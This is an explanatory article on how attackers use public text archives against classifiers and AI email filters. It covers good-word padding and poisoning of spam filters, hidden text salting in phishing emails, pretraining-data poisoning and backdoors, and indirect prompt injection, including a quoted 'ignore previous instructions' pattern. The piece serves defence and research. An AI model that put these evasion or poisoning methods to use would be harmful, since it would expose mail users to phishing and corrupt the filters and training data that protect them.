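# How attackers use public text archives against AI systems

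## What a public text archive is and how attackers use one

A public text archive is a collection of text that anyone can read in bulk, such as a newsletter archive, a fiction site, a code host or a web crawl. Attackers copy harmless text from these archives to disguise malicious messages, and they add text to the archives so that AI systems will later process it or learn from it. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described a phishing email that posed as a cloud-storage renewal notice. Its code also contained a long passage from a genuine Adidas newsletter in font size zero, so the recipient saw only the fake notice while mail-screening software processed both.

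### Who can read an archive and who can write in it

Marketers and bargain hunters use Milled, a search engine for 51.7 million marketing emails from about 103,000 online brands. Anyone can search it, and a paid plan gives access to the full archive back to 2012. Adding text is harder, because Milled fills the collection from the roughly 19,000 emails it receives each day, so text gets in when a brand mails it out. Email Love advertised a smaller collection of more than 411,000 emails in *The ultimate search engine for email* (2026).

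Nearly anyone can post text on serial fiction sites. On GoodNovel, an app for very long online novels, writers can post without signing a contract, according to Writer Beware's *Bad Contract Alert* (2022), though readers must pay for some of the novels. The fan fiction site Archive of Our Own (AO3) listed 16.55 million works and 9.8 million users in late December 2025. Most of those works can be copied in bulk. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, by a user called nyuuzyou, describes a copy of about 12.6 million works, made by checking every work number from 1 to 63.2 million and keeping whatever was public. Hugging Face, the data-sharing site that hosted the copy, disabled access to it after a copyright takedown notice.

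The code host GitHub reported more than 180 million users and 630 million software projects in October 2025, according to Heise's *GitHub*, a news story on the company's annual review. Users can put any text they like in their own projects, but a change to someone else's project needs its maintainers' approval. Wikipedia is less restrictive. Any visitor can edit most articles, volunteers undo bad edits afterwards, and a public history keeps the earlier versions.

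Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages every month and gives the copies away, is different again because nobody writes in it directly. Text gets in when the crawler visits a page containing it, and that page may belong to the attacker or to someone whose comment section is open. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Much of what language models learn from comes this way. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl accounts for 97 percent of the available documents in Dolma 3, a recent training corpus, and Wikipedia for 0.067 percent.

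### How a text classifier reaches a verdict

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that uses past examples to sort texts into categories. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) explains how the spam filter SpamBayes works. Most of the filter's arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

People first label old mail as spam or as legitimate mail, known as ham. For each word, SpamBayes calculates the share of spam that contains it and the share of ham that does. The word's raw score is the spam share divided by the sum of the two shares. If a word occurs in 20 percent of the spam and 5 percent of the ham, its score is 0.20 divided by 0.25, or 0.8. A word that is equally common in both scores 0.5, and a word that occurs only in ham scores 0. Because one or two occurrences are weak evidence, the program pulls the scores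 of rare words towards a preset value.

To score a new message, SpamBayes combines the scores of its most informative words into one number between 0 and 1, using a statistical test known as Fisher's method. On the default settings, a message at 0.15 or below counts as ham, a message above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything between is "unsure". A word's score does not depend on its neighbours or on who put it there, and every ham-like word included in the calculation pulls the total towards ham.

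Many later classifiers use neural networks, which take context into account, and some mail filters now pass the message to a language model. These systems still work in much the same way. Developers train the program on past examples, and it turns new text into a score or a label.

A spam filter has to process mail from strangers, so nobody can vet the text that goes into it. Strangers' mail also gets into its training data, because spam changes and an organisation has to retrain its filter from time to time (weekly, say) on new mail. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an attacker can get messages into that training set, and they thought this would be easy. If the organisation retrains on all its mail, the training set will include any email the attacker sends. If staff label the training mail by hand, the attacker's messages still go in, correctly labelled as spam.

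### How a language model is trained and then used

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a vast amount of raw internet text, which is called pre-training. They then train it on a much smaller set of good example answers, and often on people's judgements about which answers are better. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, notes that developers commonly scrape pre-training text from a wide range of public sources. This leaves the models more exposed to anyone who can tamper with those sources.

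Graf and colleagues point out that these datasets are too large for people to scrutinise. Software does the checking instead, and no person has to read the text at any point. A curation pipeline, the series of steps that turns crawled pages into training data, extracts the plain text from each page. It then drops pages that come from blocked addresses, are in the wrong language, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. It removes duplicates and scores the remaining pages for quality. Control is split among the site owner, who decides whether outsiders can post on a page, the crawler's operator, who decides what to copy, and the model's developer, who decides what the pipeline keeps.

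Unchecked text also reaches models after training. When a company connects a model to a mailbox, a document store or the web, software places whatever it retrieves in the model's input, next to the user's request. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these systems' weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. A sentence from a stranger's web page and a sentence from the user are both text in the same input. Developers can train a model to give the user's words priority, or mark off the outside material, but neither measure is guaranteed to work.

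### Evasion, poisoning and indirect prompt injection

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained classifier misjudges it, while poisoning means changing the data a model learns from so that the model changes. The distinction is older than language models. In their work on spam, Nelson and colleagues distinguished exploratory attacks from causative ones. In an exploratory attack, the attacker sends crafted messages to an unaltered filter to see how it handles them. In a causative attack, the attacker influences the training data. In these terms, evasion is exploratory and poisoning is causative. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction but call the two kinds deployment-time and training-time attacks.

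The 2008 scheme also sorted attacks by the kind of mistake the attacker wants the filter to make. An attacker may want it to let spam through or to block legitimate mail. Blocking legitimate mail can keep a particular message, such as a competitor's bid, from arriving, or make the filter so annoying that its owner switches it off. Nelson and colleagues concentrated on this second kind of attack, in which poisoning makes the filter stricter.

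Some attacks need access to both a model's training data and its inputs. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker has to get examples into the training data first and the trigger into an input later.

Indirect prompt injection arrived with language models that process other people's documents. An attacker places text in a document to steer what the model does or concludes, without dealing with the model directly. The person harmed is often the model's own user. Common Crawl found a few examples when it analysed 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners write for language models, from its July 2026 crawl. The attack doesn't alter the model's training, so it is an exploratory attack in the older scheme. But it can do much more damage than fooling a spam filter, which only produces a wrong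 verdict. A model inside an email program, for example, might forward private messages to the attacker.

Email security companies disagree about how to classify the Adidas message. Bertiger and Wescott call it indirect prompt injection, of a kind that contains no command but nudges a model towards the wrong conclusion. Mimecast, in *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*, objects to using the term for everything hidden in an email and treats ordinary evasion separately. The definition above is wide enough to cover the Adidas email if a language model does the filtering. But evasion is the safer name, because the newsletter copy contains no instructions and an attacker could use it the same way against a filter that only counts words.

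### Copying from an archive and planting text in one

Borrowed text is harmless text that an attacker copies from elsewhere into a malicious message to change how a filter classifies it. To get it from a public archive, the attacker only needs to be able to read the archive. Copying a passage doesn't change the archive, and the attacker looks like any other reader, so the operator has no trace of the attack to find.

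Bulk copying is a partial exception. In *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, the Organization for Transformative Works said that AO3, which it runs, limits how fast visitors can request pages and watches its traffic for signs of mass collection. These measures would not stop a phisher who needs only four paragraphs of dialogue. The organization also conceded that it would be difficult or impossible to block all scraping without blocking legitimate uses, since search engines and academic researchers use the same techniques.

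Second-hand copies weaken the archive's position further. Once the organisation learned that Common Crawl held AO3 text, it added code in December 2022 asking the crawler to stay away, but it had no means of removing what existing datasets already contained. Authors can restrict a work to registered users, which offers some protection from then on. Somebody who takes a passage from one of the older datasets never touches AO3's servers at all. (Copying needs no permission in the technical sense. Copyright still applies, as the takedown notice against nyuuzyou's dataset shows, but it applies after the fact.)

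Planted text is text that an attacker puts into an archive or web page so that a model will read it or train on it. The attacker needs a way to add the text, such as a website, an account, an open comment form, or a code change that a maintainer accepts. An attacker can also buy a web address that a dataset still lists as a source, a route that Graf and colleagues mention from earlier research. The dataset's users then download whatever the attacker has put there.

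Planting text almost always leaves evidence, because the text has to stay in place until a crawler or a model reads it. In the meantime, other people can find it, often with an account name and a date attached. A crawl may preserve a dated copy even if the attacker later deletes the original. But a single month's crawl can contain 2.16 billion pages, so people are unlikely to notice any one planted comment.

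An attacker who borrows text for a phishing email can use it the same day, but one who plants text for training has to wait and cannot choose which pages a developer will use. Graf and colleagues therefore treat the attacker's influence over training as indirect and probabilistic.

### What "reputation" can mean

Copying a passage from an archive lets an attacker borrow the archive's good reputation in only one of several possible senses.

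Sender reputation is tied to the address or domain a message comes from. Bertiger and Wescott list a first-time sender and suspicious links among the signals that exposed the Adidas email. Adding newsletter text to a message doesn't change who sent it or where its links lead.

A page's reputation comes from the site that hosts it. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested includes a blocklist that removes pages based on their web address, regardless of their text. An attacker who comments on a reputable site gets past that check because the site isn't on the blocklist. An edit to Wikipedia also gets past it, for as long as the edit stays up.

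Resemblance is a property of the text itself, namely how closely it matches mail or pages that a system has accepted before. SpamBayes measures it through word scores. The Dolma 3 pipeline uses a classifier to give each page a quality score, and keeps the page if the score passes the threshold for its topic. The Adidas passage supplied only resemblance, since it came without Adidas's mail servers or the archive's web address. Bertiger and Wescott say the newsletter was chosen because filters were known not to have marked it as spam. The attacker can hardly have been sure of that, because a newsletter's presence in an archive shows only that the archive received it. Still, it is reasonable to guess that other people's filters accepted a large brand's newsletter, and that may be enough against a filter that relies mainly on words, as SpamBayes does.

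## How words from public collections fooled early spam filters

By the summer of 2003, spammers were designing messages to get past filters that count words. Paul Graham, a programmer and early champion of these filters, wrote in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that spammers could do this only by adding more words that the filter associates with good mail or using fewer that it associates with spam. Researchers call the first method a good word attack. It requires a supply of legitimate-looking words, and public collections of text were an obvious source.

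### Why added words can cancel suspicious ones

Many filters of the time used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. The filter starts from the odds that any incoming message is spam. It then multiplies those odds, for each word in the message, by the word's probability of appearing in spam divided by its probability of appearing in legitimate mail. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

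log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Here P(word | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word. The first term, the prior log odds, depends only on how much of the mail is spam. Every later term is the weight of one word. The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam, negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and zero if it is equally common in both. The filter blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

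Suppose 60 percent of incoming mail is spam, so the prior log odds are about 0.4, and the filter's owner has set the threshold at 2. The word weights in this example are invented.

| Item | Weight (invented) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Prior log odds | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| "refinance" | +2.2 | 2.6 |
| "free" | +1.1 | 3.7 |
| "click" | +0.9 | 4.6 |
| "agenda" (added) | −1.1 | 3.5 |
| "minutes" (added) | −0.9 | 2.6 |
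| "Thursday" (added) | −0.8 | 1.8 |

The original advertisement scores 4.6, or odds of about 100 to 1 that it is spam, and the filter blocks it. "Refinance" counts for as much as before, but the three added words lower the total to 1.8, or about 6 to 1, and the message goes through.

The method is called "naive" because, like SpamBayes, it ignores a word's neighbours, so "agenda" helps the spammer even in a loan advertisement. But the spammer can't see the filter's weights and has to guess which words have strongly negative ones.

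### Guessing the good words from public text

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well an outsider could guess which words would get spam past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 2004, which volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. They then tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month.

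One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which in this setting is the same as logistic regression. Both add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold, but naive Bayes works out each weight separately from word counts, while maximum entropy fits all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10 percent of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users mislabelling their messages. On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent fewer spam messages than the naive Bayes filter.

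To compare the attacks, the researchers rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. A set of words whose weights add up to −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through. If the words on a list have a typical weight of −0.01, a spammer needs about 100 of them to do this.

They took ordinary English words from four collections: 19,043 Reuters news articles from 1987, the written part of the British National Corpus (a large sample of British English), its spoken part, and a list of the most common words on the discussion network Usenet in 1992. They first tried the most common words in each collection. Then they ranked the words by how much more common they were in the collection than in a month of spam from the public archive spamarchive.org. The table shows how many added words it took to get the median blocked spam past each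 filter.

| Collection | Commonest words: naive Bayes | Commonest words: maximum entropy | Ranked against spam: naive Bayes | Ranked against spam: maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

These figures are extrapolations from the typical weight of the words on each list, and some exceed the number of words on that list.

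Lowd and Meek also tried adding random dictionary words, which made messages look more like spam. The average dictionary word had a positive weight in both filters, meaning that it raised a message's spam score. Many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, and most email was spam, so a random word was more likely to have appeared in spam than in legitimate email when the filters were trained.

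The most common words did help, but so weakly that a spammer would have to add far more padding than advertisement. Spammers use "and" and "because" like everyone else, so these words do little to distinguish legitimate mail from spam. Ranking words by how much more common they were in ordinary text than in spam solved this problem. With the Reuters articles, it cut the number of words needed to beat naive Bayes from 1,350 to 112. The ranking works because it is close to the filter's own calculation. An attacker with the filter's training mail could reproduce the naive Bayes weights exactly, and one with two public collections, one of ordinary text and one of spam, can approximate them fairly well.

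The four collections ranked in opposite orders against the two filters, with Reuters first against naive Bayes and last against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek report this without explaining it. A likely reason is that naive Bayes gives a word a clearly negative weight if it appears a few times in legitimate mail and never in spam, and news reports contain many words that spammers rarely use. Training the maximum entropy filter keeps a word's weight close to zero unless the word helps to sort many messages, which would favour the everyday vocabulary of Usenet over the rarer words of a business report. The style of the text may be only part of the explanation, because the ranked Usenet list had 250 words and the others had 1,000.

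### What test messages and retraining changed

An attacker who can see which messages the filter blocks can test words instead of guessing. Lowd and Meek simulated an attacker with an account behind the filter who starts with one blocked message and one accepted message. The attacker changes the accepted message one word at a time until the filter blocks it, which leaves a message just over the spam threshold. Any dictionary word that gets this message accepted again when added is a good word. A longer procedure also finds suspicious words and uses them to offset the good words, which identifies the strongest good ones.

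Against naive Bayes, the simple procedure cut the number of added words from 112 to 59, using about 3,100 test messages. The longer one cut it to 29 but took about 62,000. Against maximum entropy, the simple procedure cut the number from 149 to 20 with about 4,300 test messages, and the longer one cut it to 9 with about 69,000.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to beat once the attacker could test it. Its most negative word weight was −0.63, so adding that one word could lower the median spam's score by almost two-thirds of the amount needed to reach the inbox. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.13. When Lowd and Meek trained a new maximum entropy filter with tighter limits on its weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but naive Bayes was still harder to beat.

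Whether so many test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 to get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The attacker also needs a way to see the results. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming attacked POPFile, a spam filter he had written, by sending one user 10,000 spams with hidden images that let him see which ones had arrived. He found a small set of words that got spam past the filter. But as he pointed out in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), this method fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images. When he added random words without feedback, only 0.04 percent of the spam got through.

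Lowd and Meek found that only frequent retraining was an effective defence. They took a set of 5,000 messages and padded each spam with good words they had found through test messages, until it got past the filter or they had added 100 words. They added this set to the training data, with extra copies to give it more weight, and then repeated the attack on a second set of 5,000. Before retraining, the padding had cut the amount of spam that the naive Bayes filter blocked by 63 percent with words from the simple procedure and by 87 percent with words from the longer one. It had cut the amount that the maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99 percent with either set of words. After retraining, both filters blocked practically as much spam as they had before any attack.

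This result is encouraging, but the experiment didn't let the attacker respond with new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed "(and hope!)" that a filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists.

They were less hopeful about detecting the padding itself. A string of unrelated words looks odd, and a program could search for it. But an attacker can instead paste in ordinary paragraphs from the internet that contain many of the right words. The archive then supplies whole passages as well as vocabulary.

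*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) summarises a 2005 study in which Webb and colleagues tested a similar attack. They combined spam with portions of legitimate emails and ran the result through four filters. Accuracy dropped from as high as 98 percent on normal mail to between 50 and 75 percent. Training the filters on a mixture of normal and camouflaged messages improved accuracy again.

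Jorgensen and colleagues ran their own padding tests, a kind that researchers still use on current detectors. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in each test set. The share of all spam that a naive Bayes filter caught fell from 98 to 50 percent, about what would happen if every padded message got through. The padding worked this well even though only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 that the filters took into account.

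Jorgensen and colleagues designed a defence to stop good words from offsetting bad ones. The most successful version sorted a message's words into suspicious, neutral and innocent groups, and classified the message as spam if any group looked like spam. It caught 96 percent of spam before the attack and 93 percent after. When they gave the attacker good words from the filter's own training mail, limited to words the filter used, they considered every filter, including this one, defeated for practical purposes.

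### The dispute over realistic test mail

An earlier experiment had more mixed results. For their 2004 paper *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu took one short spam, an advertisement for a spyware remover, and padded it with 10 to 400 random words, making 1,000 versions at each length. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections, then tested the padded versions on both.

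CRM114 never let a padded message through, whichever words were added. SpamBayes did much worse. With 100 words from a list of common English words, it classed 943 of the 1,000 messages as legitimate and the other 57 as "unsure". With 100 random dictionary words, it classed none as legitimate and 978 as "unsure", but with 400 it classed 858 as legitimate. Adding the original advertisement to the training data helped only a little, as 735 of the messages with 100 common words still passed.

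Wittel and Wu didn't establish why the filters differed. The common words pushed CRM114's scores further towards spam, and Wittel and Wu suggested that the padding might contain word sequences the filter had learned to associate with spam. If so, a filter that uses word sequences has some protection against unconnected words, though perhaps less against a genuine paragraph. SpamBayes also learned from all 6,000 messages, while CRM114 learned only from those it misclassified, so the result isn't a clean comparison of the two designs.

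The paper puzzled people who worked on SpamBayes. According to Nelson and colleagues, the program scores a message on at most 150 words and ignores any word whose score lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Common English words ought to fall in that range and have no effect.

One explanation was that the test message had lost almost all its headers, the lines at the top of an email that record its sender and the servers it passed through. Pitt (2004) raised this objection in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list. SpamBayes scores headers as well as the body, and padding the body doesn't change them. In the same discussion, Meyer (2004) noted that only the "From" and "Subject" lines were left. He also criticised the mixing of mail from different collections and pointed out that Wittel and Wu had removed spam-like words from their list of common words,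 which favoured the attacker.

Pitt suspected the training mail too. Three thousand legitimate messages from a public collection probably contain more common words than one person's mail does. Epler (2004) checked this against his own SpamBayes data, looking up the 100 commonest English words. Some leaned strongly towards spam, and few leaned more than slightly the other way. (His raw counts probably exaggerate the lean, because he seems to have had more spam than legitimate mail on file. Even "the" appeared in 1,886 spams and 1,101 good messages.)

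Meyer then repeated the experiment. When he used public collections like those in the paper, SpamBayes accepted 986 of 1,000 messages with 200 added words. When he used a collection of his own mail and spam, it accepted none, however many words were added and whichever of three training methods he used. The attack still had some effect, because the filter marked as many as 903 of the 1,000 messages "unsure" in one test. But under two of the training methods, adding more than about 100 words made the spam easier to recognise again.

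Meyer used the same advertisement with the same missing headers in both cases, so the difference came from the mail the filter had learned from, not the headers. His rerun doesn't show how much a full set of headers would have helped.

### Using public vocabulary to poison a filter

Retraining protects a filter from good words, but it also exposes the filter to the poisoning that Nelson and colleagues studied. Their attacker sends emails filled with ordinary words from public sources. Once the filter has trained on these emails as spam, it treats those words as signs of spam.

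A few attack emails can be enough because they can sharply raise the spam scores of rare words. Suppose a training set has 5,000 spams and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a fairly rare word occurs in 10 of the legitimate messages and no spam (the word counts are invented). The word's raw SpamBayes score is 0, the most innocent possible. If 101 attack emails containing the word are added to the spam, it occurs in 2 percent of the spam and 0.2 percent of the legitimate mail, and its score rises to about 0.91. The same attack would raise the score of a word that occurs in 40 percent of both kinds of mail only from 0.50 to 0.51. One email can contain tens of thousands of rare words.

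Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on SpamBayes with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. One version of the attack email contained all 98,568 words of an English dictionary. Another contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet posts. With 101 attack emails, about 1 percent of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. The researchers thought most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on at that error rate.

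The dictionary did less damage than the words from Usenet posts, although it was larger. It included words that nobody writes, and spoiling their scores doesn't help an attacker. It also lacked the slang and common misspellings that people use in both Usenet posts and email.

The attack was larger than the 1 percent figure suggests, because the messages were enormous. With 204 attack emails, or 2 percent of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail, and the dictionary version contained 7 times as many. Anyone who checked the size of the messages would notice. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged this and said an attacker could adapt to such a check, but they didn't test smaller messages.

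*A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) describes an earlier form of the idea. Graham-Cumming reports that adding common English words to spam reduced the share of blocked messages that really were spam from 84 to 67 percent in one case and from 94 to 84 percent in the other. Graham-Cumming tried to poison a filter so that it would let more spam through instead. He used made-up eight-letter strings rather than real words, and needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered.

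An attacker who wants to stop one particular email needs far fewer words. For instance, a contractor trying to block a rival's bid could fill the attack emails with the names of the rival's company, products and staff. Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of attack on 20 target messages, with 300 attack emails and a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of the words in a target, the attack changed how the filter classified it in 60 percent of cases.

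The researchers tested two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how each new message affects the filter before adding it to the training data. The program trains one small filter with the message and another without it, compares their mistakes on 50 labelled emails, and repeats this five times. If the message does too much damage, the program rejects it. This caught every dictionary-style attack email and wrongly rejected none of the 120 ordinary spams in the test. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4. But the method couldn't tell the contractor's emails from ordinary spam, because they affect how the filter treats one future message, which the 50 test emails may not resemble.

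The second defence recalculated the filter's two thresholds after each training, on the theory that the attack raises all scores and leaves their order much the same. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack emails were just 1 percent of the training set. The user would have had to sort that spam by hand.

### Archives that resemble the recipient's own mail

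An archive is most useful to an attacker when its text resembles the mail that the filter already accepts. That is why Usenet posts worked better than a dictionary for poisoning filters. Spam padded with common English words got past a filter trained on public mail, but not one trained on Meyer's mail. Whose mail the filter learned from also matters. Lowd and Meek attacked filters trained on the pooled mail of many Hotmail users, and general collections of news and conversation resembled that mail closely enough to work.

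Spammers have more trouble guessing which words a filter treats as innocent when it is trained on one person's mail. Graham argued in 2002, in a passage that Graham-Cumming quotes, that the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the terms used in their work. These differ for every recipient, and he believed spammers had no way to find them out.

Public archives weaken that argument for anyone who writes in public. In *spam classification breaker*, a thread on a programmers' mailing list, Montanaro (2004) said Graham-Cumming hadn't needed to send 10,000 test emails. He could have found suitable words in web pages, Usenet posts and mailing-list archives containing his address, which spammers already crawled to collect addresses. Graham-Cumming replied that he had tried this, and that his filter treated around 40 percent of the uncommon words he found near his address as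 "pure ham", but that the method worked less well than sending test messages.

Peters (2004) described an even simpler version in the same discussion. The spammer finds something the target has posted to a public mailing list and sends the advertisement as a reply, keeping the subject line and quoting the whole post. The quoted text is almost certain to contain words the target's filter associates with legitimate email, and people open replies to their own messages. Peters had seen this only very rarely. It takes much more work than sending one email to millions of addresses, and a reader who opens a reply and finds an advertisement is more likely to be annoyed than to buy anything.

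## Newsletters and fiction hidden in phishing emails

Padding can give an attacker away if the recipient sees it. A cloud-storage notice that ends with several paragraphs about running shoes looks odd, and fewer people will click on its links. Companies write most of their marketing email in HTML, the code behind web pages, which a mail program uses to display the message. Attackers can easily hide padding in this code so that the recipient never sees it, but software that reads the code directly will still process it.

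Researchers use the term "hidden text salting" for putting text in an email that software reads but the recipient cannot see. Attackers shrink the text, match its colour to the background, make it transparent or push it outside the visible area. They can also exploit the two versions an email may contain, one in plain text and one in HTML. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) explains that some attackers put the lure only in the HTML version and fill the plain-text version with harmless text, so a filter that checks only the plain-text version misses the lure.

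Bergholz and other researchers were already working on hidden text salting in 2008, according to *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024). Later authors broadened the term to include tricks that the recipient can see, such as extra characters or pictures made of letters. Counts of "salted" emails are hard to compare because two companies may define the term differently.

### The two emails that Sublime Security caught

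The cloud-storage notice with the Adidas text looked to the recipient like an ordinary scam with a strangely dated offer at the bottom. Software that read the email's code also received more than 200 hidden words, mostly small print from an Adidas sale for loyalty scheme members. They included the sale dates, excluded products, a copyright notice and the company's address in Portland, Oregon.

However, the hidden text opened with what looks like the scam's own headline, an urgent warning about losing files, repeated three times. Bertiger and Wescott don't comment on this. It may have been an error in whatever tool assembled the email, since the headline added suspicious words to a passage meant to dilute them.

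The attacker presumably hoped a filter would treat the message like the real newsletter, much as innocent words offset suspicious ones in the spam filters of 2003. Bertiger and Wescott think hidden text could change an AI system's verdict if the text is rich enough and the other warning signs are weak. In this email the other signs were strong. Besides the links and the unfamiliar sender, Sublime's system detected urgent language and brand impersonation.

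The other email posed as a health-insurance announcement. The recipient saw a neat layout with rounded boxes and coloured buttons, followed by what looked like empty space. That space contained a story of about 340 words, in small type almost the same colour as the background. In the story, three colleagues review a draft guide, discuss its tone and agree to look at it again in a few days.

Bertiger and Wescott suggest that the attacker wanted a filter to mistake the message for writing that authors send to subscribers through Substack or Patreon. Sublime's Autonomous Security Analyst, an AI agent that examines suspicious mail, still classed the email as malicious and described the irrelevant story as a way of evading spam filters.

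Bertiger and Wescott call their own agent the main target of this email. But nothing they published about the message ties it to one company's product, and an attacker sending phishing emails in bulk would want to get past as many filters as possible. The broader claim that attackers now pad emails with AI filters in mind has some support from outside the companies that sell such filters. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run service that monitors attacks, examined padding in a phishing sample and concluded that it didn't seem designed to defeat traditional checks on size or randomness. It thought the padding might make sense against the growing number of products that use AI or other language analysis to assess a message.

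Sublime caught both emails, but a company choosing examples for its blog is likely to choose ones it caught. Wescott also told the trade news site IT Brew, "We did not see it work". That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an email that fools the filter doesn't appear among the filter's catches, so Sublime would have to learn about it another way, such as from a recipient's report.

### What "less than 1%" refers to

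Sublime published its post on 5 May 2026. Two days later, Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reported that these attacks made up less than 1 percent of the traffic Sublime sees, but this misreads the post. Bertiger and Wescott gave that figure for prompt injection "in headline form", which orders a model to ignore its previous instructions. They described hidden text that makes a malicious message look harmless as the most frequent kind of prompt injection they were seeing.

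Later posts from the company strongly support this. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote that "almost all" of the prompt injection attacks Sublime had been seeing were attempts to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools. Filar and Luthra made much the same point about a week later.

Sublime's vocabulary probably contributed to the confusion. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* defines direct prompt injection as an attempt to make an AI agent take some action, and indirect prompt injection as an attempt to change a verdict about an email. More commonly, a hidden order to an email assistant is also called indirect, so a reader used to that meaning could easily think Sublime's post is about hidden orders.

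None of this shows how common hidden borrowed text is. Bertiger and Wescott don't say what the 1 percent is a share of, though they probably mean all prompt injection. It is also unclear what "almost all" is a share of, and the phrase covers any text meant to sway a verdict, whether the attacker copied or generated it. The closest to a count is what Wescott told IT Brew, that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in the week of the interview, about three months after he first saw the tactic.

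Phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants may also have become more common since May. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* on a campaign that the email security company Barracuda had analysed. The instructions could make the recipient's AI assistant present the message as urgent or legitimate. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

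### What the larger counts include

Barracuda announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected more than a million phishing attacks with text salting since April. The figure counts individual emails, according to Underhill (2026) in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*. The emails told recipients that reward points or gift cards were about to expire. The attackers sent them from hacked legitimate websites or from lookalike domains set up to pass a standard check on where a message comes from.

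The hidden text was random stories, general conversation and notes like those from a work project. The attackers usually hid it in several ways at once, so that undoing one method wouldn't reveal it to a security tool. Some also inserted invisible text inside suspicious words and phrases, so that a program searching for the exact wording wouldn't find it. Barracuda counts both techniques as text salting and doesn't say how many of the million emails used each.

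A million emails is a small share of what Barracuda analyses. According to SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally*, the company analysed more than 3.1 billion emails in January 2026 and found that one in three was malicious or unwanted. If it saw similar volumes from April to mid-July, the salted emails made up roughly 3 in every 10,000 malicious or unwanted emails. This rough estimate leaves out any salted emails that didn't have a retail theme.

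Barracuda also didn't say how many salted emails reached an inbox. *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, misreported the million detections as successful evasions. Barracuda had counted emails that its systems detected, so the number isn't evidence that any of them got through.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, watched for hidden text salting from March 2024 to July 2025. It found salt most often in the body of the email, but also in attachments, headers and the preview line that mail programs show beside the subject. The salt consisted of stray characters, whole paragraphs or comments in the code. One email supposedly from a health insurer had a hidden preview line about soup recipes. Another, in English, contained hidden French words that confused the language detection in Microsoft's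 system.

These examples show that attackers used hidden text well before Sublime's post, but few appear to use borrowed text. The paragraphs in one attachment were strings of German phrases that didn't form proper sentences, so the attacker hadn't copied them from a newsletter or a novel.

Talos compared spam with legitimate mail for only about a month, from 30 July to 1 September 2025. It searched for nine formatting settings that can hide content and found them far more often in spam, but it didn't check what they were hiding. Legitimate companies use the same settings to hide tracking images, which tell them when someone opens an email, and to switch between layouts for phones and computers. The messages also came from customers who had changed the filter's original label, so they were disputed cases and not a representative sample of email. Talos concluded that attackers' hidden irrelevant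 text appears mostly, if not always, in spam. This is plausible, but the count included every use of those settings, whatever they hid.

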